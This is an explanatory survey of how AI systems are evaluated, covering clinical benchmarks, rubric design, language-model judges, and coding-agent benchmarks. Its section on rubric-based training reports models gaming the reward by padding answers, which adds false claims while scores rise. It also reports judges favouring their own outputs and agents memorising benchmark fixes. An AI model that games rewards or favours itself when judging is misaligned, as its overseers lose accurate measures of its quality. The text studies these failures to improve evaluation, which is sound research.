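In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for clinicians' work. Its 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary by a physician, reports that one physician writes the conversation and its rubric, and others review both and settle ambiguities. About a third of the tasks are attempts to make a model fail.

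OpenAI also asked physicians in the relevant specialties to answer the tasks, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. They scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The specialists missed more than half of the points that other physicians thought worth awarding. Their answers may have had real gaps, or the rubrics may have rewarded a thoroughness that a busy doctor would consider unnecessary. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation, because it found that a separate panel of physicians rated a newer model's responses above those written by physicians.

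A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so HealthBench Professional adjusts for length. The adjusted score is

s_adj = s − c(ℓ − 2000),

where s is the original score between 0 and 1, ℓ is the length in characters and c sets the size of the penalty. The value of c takes off about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000.

The length adjustment can change which model comes first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the original benchmark, with a penalty 2.7 times as large. The medical model KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, scored 25.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with answers of about 1,700 characters, scored 41.2. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would score about 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39, so which model is better on this benchmark depends partly on how heavily extra length should be penalized.

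Scores also depend on details that leaderboards may omit. In 22% of the tasks, the user asks a follow-up question, but OpenAI's standard testing code passes on only the last message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's medical agent scored five or six points higher when it received the whole conversation. A later version of the agent scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and about three points more with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

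### How capable the judge has to be

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) kept the rubrics fixed and varied the judge, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. An expensive model extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam papers, including the official answer if there was one. Two cheaper models then answered the questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before replying). These six configurations also graded all the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers to check that the judges placed them at the bottom and top of the scale, which they almost always did.

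Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More effort in writing the answers raised one model's score by 14 percentage points, but more effort in grading changed scores by less than one point. Larger and more expensive judges gave nearly the same scores as smaller, cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. On a measure where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable, reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, but fell to 0.628 when judges had neither the answer nor the criteria. Scores also rose by 7 percentage points, and judges that put in more effort did better. Without the official answer, a judge has to work out what a good answer contains, which takes more ability than checking for it.

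These results suggest that most of the difficulty lies in writing the standard. But a question with an official answer is only partly open-ended. The essays are more like cover letters or advice, and even with a 26-level rubric, the judges scored all six configurations' essays within four percentage points of one another. Because no human marker had graded the essays, Lin could not say whether they were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

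Even when judge models agree with each other, a human marker may not agree with them. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models a reference answer and a step-by-step rubric for grading 224 maths answers by high school students. The best judge matched the expert's mark exactly 38% of the time, while a second human grader did so on 82% of a smaller sample. The judges did better on solutions written by language models, with the best one matching the expert's mark 68% of the time. Lin's judges graded only models' answers and the two test sheets, so their task may have been easier.

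*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five low-priced AI judges with human verdicts. Two were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, and three were fast language models. The test used 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, from seven benchmarks including HealthBench. Grading all of them cost about 6 cents with the decision model Jev and about $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons with the language models and significantly less accurate in four.

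The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so using a cheaper one did not add an independent opinion. When Jev was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. This limits the value of a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, but this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

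The rubrics may be partly responsible. On six of the seven datasets with graded levels, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people had. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. A more capable judge reading the same rubric wouldn't know those conventions either, and the more expensive models that Rao and Callison-Burch tried repeated the errors. The models might instead share a weakness in reading the responses, which a better-worded rubric would not fix. The study doesn't establish which explanation is correct, but under either one, agreement between judge models, like the agreement Lin found, is weak evidence that they are right.

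### Whether a rubric makes a judgement objective

A rubric lets readers see why a response got its score, which they can't do from a bare 6 out of 10. If a reply about a headache loses points for not asking how long the pain has lasted, readers can check whether it asked and argue about whether it should have. Choosing the criteria and weights is still a judgement, but writing them down in advance stops the grader from changing the standard to suit a favourite response.

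A response graded with a rubric also earns nothing for a strength the rubric doesn't list. Suppose an applicant's cover letter names the wrong company and only one reply points this out. If the rubric's writer missed the mistake too, that reply gets no credit for its most useful comment, while another gains a point for mentioning the font. Someone comparing the replies without a rubric could prefer the one that caught the mistake.

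### Training on rubric scores

These gaps matter more when developers use rubric scores as training rewards. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same request and a judge model grades each one against the rubric. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage,

advantage = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. If four responses score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model becomes more likely to write like the last one. Over thousands of requests, it learns to do whatever earns points.

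Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained models this way on medical and science questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, many of the medical model's gains were false. Early in training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, weighted by points, and this later rose to 65%. The training judge often gave credit when a response met only one part of a criterion or merely implied what it should have stated. A better training judge kept the rate between 15% and 21%.

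A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This decline did not show up in the trained model's score on a second rubric, HealthBench, which rose throughout training.

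This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded the model for adding content. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. As the responses grew longer, they contained more false claims as well as more facts. This evidence is correlational, and judge models rather than people made the comparisons, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Rubrics with more penalties might do better. HealthBench's criteria, for example, put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults.

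Researchers have proposed several remedies. Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, suggest leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to the same request are graded with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. For example, a model might learn to begin every answer with a tidy summary because that always earns the point for "well organised". If that criterion is often left out, the summary earns the point less often.

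In the experiments, the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell. Leaving out about half the criteria at each training step slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 16.4 percentage points from its peak with this method, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so these results don't show whether the method reduces faults that no rubric lists.

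Other remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Revising a rubric can close a loophole that the model has exposed, but only after the fault is detected. One way to detect faults is to repeat the comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues made without a rubric. A developer could do this at intervals during training, preferably with people as well as judge models, and stop if these evaluators begin to prefer the older version of the model.

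## Using a language model as the judge

Judge models do most rubric grading because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two judge models score 2,000 responses for $77.81 and estimated that human grading would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how closely the models' verdicts match those of careful people and whether the mismatches are biased in one direction.

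### From prompt to verdict

For a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sends the judge model a prompt containing the user's request, the two responses and instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. The model writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B or C, where C is a tie. The prompt also tells the model to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, but the evaluator has to test whether it does.

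For a pointwise score, the prompt contains one response, and the judge model gives it a grade or a verdict on each criterion of a rubric. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer for comparison.

Careful evaluators run each comparison twice, once with each response first. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, combine the two verdicts like this:

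| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A | tie | A |
| A | B | tie |
| tie | tie | tie |

If each pair is judged in both orders and conflicting verdicts count as ties, a judge that always picks the first response will produce only ties. The same model can also give different verdicts on identical prompts, because it generates text partly at random. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by running every judgement five times and taking the majority verdict.

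### Agreement with people

Much of the early support for judge models came from MT-bench in 2023. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 80% to 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% to 82% of the time, according to figures that Yang, Hu and colleagues cite. GPT-4 therefore predicted a person's choice about as well as another person would have.

A judge's average agreement with people can hide poor performance on close pairs. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs where one response is clearly better and 55% of close pairs. If 70 of 100 pairs are clear, its overall agreement is 83%. Two models near the top of a leaderboard will produce mostly close pairs, so the judge may do little better than guessing on the comparison readers care about most. Excluding ties also raises the average, because it removes many of the pairs that people found hardest to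 separate.

The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's in 55 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 83 of the 100. If the 17 errors are equally likely on A's wins and B's, the judge gives A about 53 wins and A still comes first. If all 17 are on pairs where people preferred A, the judge gives A only 38 wins and B comes first.

Evaluators therefore test judges for particular biases. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges lists several things that can sway a verdict: longer answers, the order of the options, grammar and formatting, and outputs from related models.

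### Position

Swapping the order of the two responses tests for position bias and also corrects for it. If a judge consistently favors the first response, each model benefits equally often and the bias cancels out.

Swapping the order of the responses does not fix a judge whose choices are partly random. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a judge in four languages and found that in Swahili it chose the same response in both orders only 48% of the time. A judge that always chose the first response would score 0% on this measure, and one that guessed would score 50%. The judge's overall position bias was within the acceptable range in every language, so noise was probably the larger problem. Its accuracy in Swahili was still 66%, which alone would have made it look more reliable than it was.

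Other judges are much less sensitive to order. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found position biases of at most 0.04, where 0 means no bias. Their bias towards style, mostly towards markdown over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. An evaluator who only swaps the order of the answers may therefore leave the larger style bias uncorrected.

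### Length and layout

An evaluator can test for length bias by padding a response without adding anything useful and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version. In Soumik's tests, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer responses, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred concise responses at −0.12. When the shorter response was cut off, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so Claude's preference for concise answers did not lead it to favour unfinished ones.

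The usual remedy is to adjust for length statistically, as Arena's style control does, with the same risk of penalising useful detail. The adjustment has to be fitted to the judge in use. If a correction fitted to the Llama judge were applied to Claude Sonnet 4's scores, it would take points from wordy models that Claude had already marked down.

A judge with a small average bias can still give unstable verdicts. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice in 36.6% of cases when they altered the length of an answer, and in 39.4% when they recast answers as comprehensive lists. These results are compatible with Soumik's near-zero figure for GPT-4o if the reversals went in both directions and largely cancelled out, although the two sets of tests also used different texts.

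Several remedies can be combined cheaply. The best combination Soumik tried used Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a tenth of a cent per judgement and reached 71.0% agreement, with a kappa of 0.549. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same remedies did slightly worse and cost about 15 times as much. The agreement and kappa for Gemini imply a chance agreement of about 36%, close to what three possible verdicts would give, so 71% is a better result here than it would be with two.

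### Leniency without a reference

Judge models also tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference answer to check them against. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, where judge models marked answers in three languages as correct or incorrect, with and without a reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the judges' decisions in some settings, and human annotations on a subset generally supported the changes.

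*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings on a scale varied from run to run and clustered near the top. Most responses look good when read alone, so the scores do little to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

One explanation, from *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), is that a judge without a reference has to answer the question itself before it can grade a response. If the judge's answer contains the same mistake as the response, the judge will mark the mistake as correct. This explanation applies only to questions with a single correct answer, because a judge cannot grade two good cover letters by checking whether they match its own.

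Kranti and Vajjala suggest grading a sample both with and without references before relying on a judge that has none. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how lenient the judge is. Writing references for every question would fix more of the errors but take more work.

### What a reference answer changes

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much difference a reference answer makes and how good it has to be. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-bench and added 160 new ones about business and finance. Experts wrote or checked a reference answer for each question. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

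GPT-4 wrote MT-bench's 40 reference answers, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer contained an arithmetic error that led to an area of 0 and the conclusion that the three points lay on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would have marked every correct answer wrong.

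Judges then marked the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human one. The table gives their agreement with the analysts as kappa:

| Judge and questions | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
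| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4, all questions | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4, questions it got wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

When the judges could not answer a question themselves, their verdicts without a human reference were only slightly or moderately better than chance. Evaluators most need a judge for these questions, because they separate strong models from weak ones. Providing a human reference removed most of the difference between these questions and the ones the judges could answer. With human references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with references it had written itself.

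A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. References written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked nearly as well as human ones. Judges rejected many correct answers when given references that had been edited to make them wrong. References taken at random from other questions did not have this effect, so a subtly wrong reference is worse than an irrelevant one or none.

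More recent judges can still depend heavily on an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on solar-cell questions whose answers a program could compute. Given the key, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the computed verdict 99.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for Qwen3-14B and 85.0% for Qwen3-8B. Without it, neither Qwen3 model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

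### References for open-ended tasks

All of these questions have one right answer, but an open-ended task has many, and a judge given a single reference may penalise the others. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this with news summaries in which people had marked the errors. Showing the judge the original article increased the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judge treated differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

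Giving the judge the source material itself was much more useful. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replies that the passages it found do not give the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages as well, the judge noted that one of them includes a price per square foot.

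On a larger set of texts, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the best judge without the source did much worse than the worst judge with it. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore pay for better material before paying for a better judge. The judge does not need the whole source. On one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

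Incomplete references cause a milder form of the same problem, so adding a reference can turn a lenient judge into a strict one. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges marked 624 answers against references. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, and most of the wrong rejections happened because the references left out acceptable answers.

Judges may also follow a reference that is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested whether four judges could check the values that an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as a date or an account number. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On two of the benchmarks, the judges' acceptance rate fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong values.

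For open-ended tasks, a checklist of requirements is often safer than a single reference answer, because many different responses can meet it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared the two approaches on a benchmark where many items have no single checkable answer. The checklist was more accurate for 11 of the 14 decision models tested. On the benchmark's questions about following precise instructions, one small model scored 50% with a checklist and 28% with a reference answer.

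### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own writing from that of other models and people more often than by chance. Further training that made a model better at this also made it favour its own outputs more strongly.

A judge's bias toward its own responses is difficult to measure because a strong model's responses may be better. If a judge prefers its own response in 70% of comparisons, it could be favouring itself, or its responses could really be better that often. An evaluator needs other evidence of which response was better to distinguish the two.

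Chen, Wei and colleagues got this evidence from tasks with known answers: mathematics, factual questions and short programs. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Two measures separate justified choices from harmful ones:

legitimate share = times the judge chose its own correct answer / times it chose its own answer

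harmful rate = times the judge chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong and the other was right

The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate share of 96.6% in mathematics, so nearly all its choices of its own answers were justified. But its harmful rate was 86%, meaning that when its own answer was the wrong one, it usually chose it anyway. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs, its answer is right 960 times and it chooses that answer in 950 of those cases. In the other 40 pairs its answer is wrong, but it still chooses it 34 times. Its legitimate share is then 950/984, or 96.5%, and its harmful rate is 34/40, or 85%.

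Stronger models tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference, at least in mathematics and on factual questions. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict lowered these rates. An evaluator using a strong judge would therefore see few errors on average, but most of them would favor the judge's own model.

A high harmful rate is still weak evidence of favouritism, because it counts only pairs where the judge got the question wrong. The judge may prefer its own answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging, and it would then also prefer another model's answer with that mistake. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how judges voted on their own answers with how they voted on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but those examples held 89.6%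 of the measured self-preference, so such mistakes do not explain most of the effect.

Methods that need a correct answer don't work for cover letters, so Yang, Hu and colleagues looked for pairs of responses that were equally good. They collected 100 responses from each of 20 models, and two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each response on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. A pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. For example, two models both suggested cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

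The researchers then measured how often each model chose its own response when the two responses were equally good, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its own responses. This removes the effect of general preferences, such as for a certain style. They studied only models that picked the better response at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large, since a model that guesses would look unbiased.

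In the study, more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and some were more biased. Asking the judge to compare the responses on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The definition of "equal" is the weak point, because the two scoring judges differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap, so some of the pairs may have differed in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method about which pairs were equal 79.8% of the time.

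Arena reported in September 2026 that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, for example, the model itself would choose them in 68%. Quality alone should not produce such a gap, because better responses should also win more human votes. But people miss factual errors, so part of the gap could be justified if a model's answers are more accurate than they look.

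The bias can also extend to related models. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that a judge favours models trained on text it wrote, and that this bias is harder to detect than others. The bias may be small for some tasks. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

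The simplest precaution is never to use a model as the judge in an evaluation that includes its own outputs or those of a closely related model. When that is impossible, a human-written reference answer helps. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. The gap was large when judges had no reference or used one they had written themselves, and much smaller when they had a human-written one.

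### Panels of judges

An evaluator can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With 17 such judges, it is right 96% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many judges there are.

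Real panels are closer to the second case than one might hope from the arithmetic. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined a panel of 17 judges on pairs from Chatbot Arena, and the panel's majority differed from the human vote 34% of the time. Some of this gap is ordinary human disagreement, because another visitor might have voted differently. The judges may also share habits, since developers train models on overlapping text with similar methods.

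Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one set of essays it was 12.8 percentage points less accurate. Their judges often repeated one another's errors. Comparing the panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because nobody knows in advance which judge that will be. Research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found that a panel of small judges from different model families can follow human raters better than one large judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

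Panels are also useful when judges differ in strictness. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three judges from different developers grade each essay and takes the median score, so one harsh judge has little effect. The judges also grade three control answers for each case: the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If all three judges gave the last two high marks, that would reveal a shared fault that the median could not remove.

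Agreement within a panel of models can also conceal disagreement among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners scored the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it left out the decisive section of the law. Three judge models scored it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. GPT-5.4 Pro noticed the same omission but treated it as minor. The models' scores look precise and are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near that average. Someone who saw only the models' scores would not learn that the examiners disagreed about whether the answer deserved to pass.

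### Whether to trust a single verdict

Even when a judge's average accuracy is known, its verdicts may be reliable on some pairs of responses and close to chance on others. Ba and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart without using the correct answers. On two of their benchmarks, five judges compared each pair in both orders under each of three rubrics (a standard one, a stricter one and one that put evidence first). A verdict that changes with the order or rubric is weak evidence of which response is better.

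The method describes each judge's probability p of choosing response A with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + random error.

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference for A on pair i, a_j is how closely judge j follows that preference, and b_j is the judge's general lean towards A. A change c in order or rubric shifts all the judges by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc.

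The fitted formula provides three warning signs for each pair. The panel may have no clear preference (U), individual judges may be uncertain or depart from what the others' verdicts predict (C), or the verdict may be sensitive to changes in order and rubric (S). The method converts each sign into a percentile between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other pairs, then combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3).

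In one case the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.79. Three of the five judges chose B, but the correct choice was A. A three-to-two vote already suggests doubt, but the method can also flag unanimous verdicts. On one Chatbot Arena pair, every judge chose A but the human voter chose B. The verdict was among the most sensitive to response order, and its risk was 0.97.

The table shows how often the majority was wrong, first on all pairs or questions and then on the half with the lowest risk:

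| Benchmark | Judges | Wrong, all items | Wrong, lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (varied requests) | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The method works best where answers are right or wrong. On human preferences, about a fifth of the verdicts it rates as safest still differ from the human vote. It also improves only modestly on a simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty, with an average error in the safest half of 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the simpler measure. In practice, it is useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check first.

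### How well current judges do

When one response is correct and the other is not, the best judges are now very accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, from November 2026, tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of such pairs. Claude Opus chose the correct response about 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so about 93% of the time with reasoning and 84% without it.

Results on open-ended tasks vary more. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, the best judge, DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference, matched human raters' verdicts 91.1% of the time (kappa 0.746). Essay grades were much harder to match in tests published by Rao and Callison-Burch in September 2026. The best of four low-priced judges gave exactly the right grade 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for human raters. Even choosing the most accurate of the four judges for each essay would not have reached the human rate, because all four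 were wrong on many essays.

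## Coding agents and the test of whether a maintainer would merge the work

Unlike an essay, code can be run to see whether it works. If a coding agent has to fix a crash, a test (a short program that checks what other code does) can show within seconds whether the crash is gone. Most coding benchmarks score agents this way. But other people also have to read the fix and build on it, and tests show little about how easy that will be. Maintainers judge this whenever they review a pull request, so some evaluators now ask whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work.

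### How tests grade a patch

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, dates from 2024. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue (a bug report or request) that a human contributor resolved with a pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

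Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A test might add an appointment on 29 February 2024 and check that the program saves it. A patch that treats that one date as a special case would pass, but the program would still crash on 29 February 2028. A better test would catch this, but no test of the program's behaviour can detect that a patch has copied the same twenty lines into four files.

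Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For one issue in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked behavior that the issue did not describe. One issue in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the contributor had fixed three bugs in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three.

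OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so the overall rate is at least 16%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at 5% to 10%.

An agent can pass a narrow test if it remembers the original fix. The tests for one problem in Django, a tool for building websites, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and the Django version that introduced it. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from some of the problems. In February 2026 it said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

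OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Some of the flaws helped agents. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and when leading models score this high, flaws on this scale can decide which of them ranks first.

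### Passing the tests without being ready to merge

Even correct tests would not measure the quality of the code. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, and none was ready to merge.

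Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems, such as verbose or brittle code. One of the four had passed even though it did not implement the main function correctly. Each fault may be easy to fix. For example, a user could tell the agent that it forgot the documentation. But one serious fault is enough to hold up a merge, and every patch that METR reviewed had at least three kinds of fault.

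The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four patches that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. So a patch that isn't mergeable can still save its user time, though METR called these estimates very rough.

Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, and the reviewers worked at METR, not on the projects. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and testing. A small company might have accepted some of these patches for an internal tool.

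### What four maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests for their own projects. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each one, the maintainer either accepted it or asked for changes and gave the main reason.

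The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, although some may have guessed. METR had not set up the agents to write proper tests, so it told the maintainers to ignore missing ones. This made the review more lenient than usual in that respect.

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, which examined the hardest problems and asked whether a working patch could fail. When tests wrongly fail a working patch, a maintainer may still reject it because of how it is written, in which case the error doesn't change the outcome. METR's check is only rough, because it didn't choose the 31 patches at random.

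Maintainers' decisions also vary. METR measured this by including 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They were reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks, and some rejections were probably a matter of taste. They still rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR used the 68% to adjust the models' scores:

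adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68.

A patch good enough to merge has a 68% chance of acceptance. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the estimated share that were good enough is therefore 34/0.68, which gives an adjusted rate of 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake.

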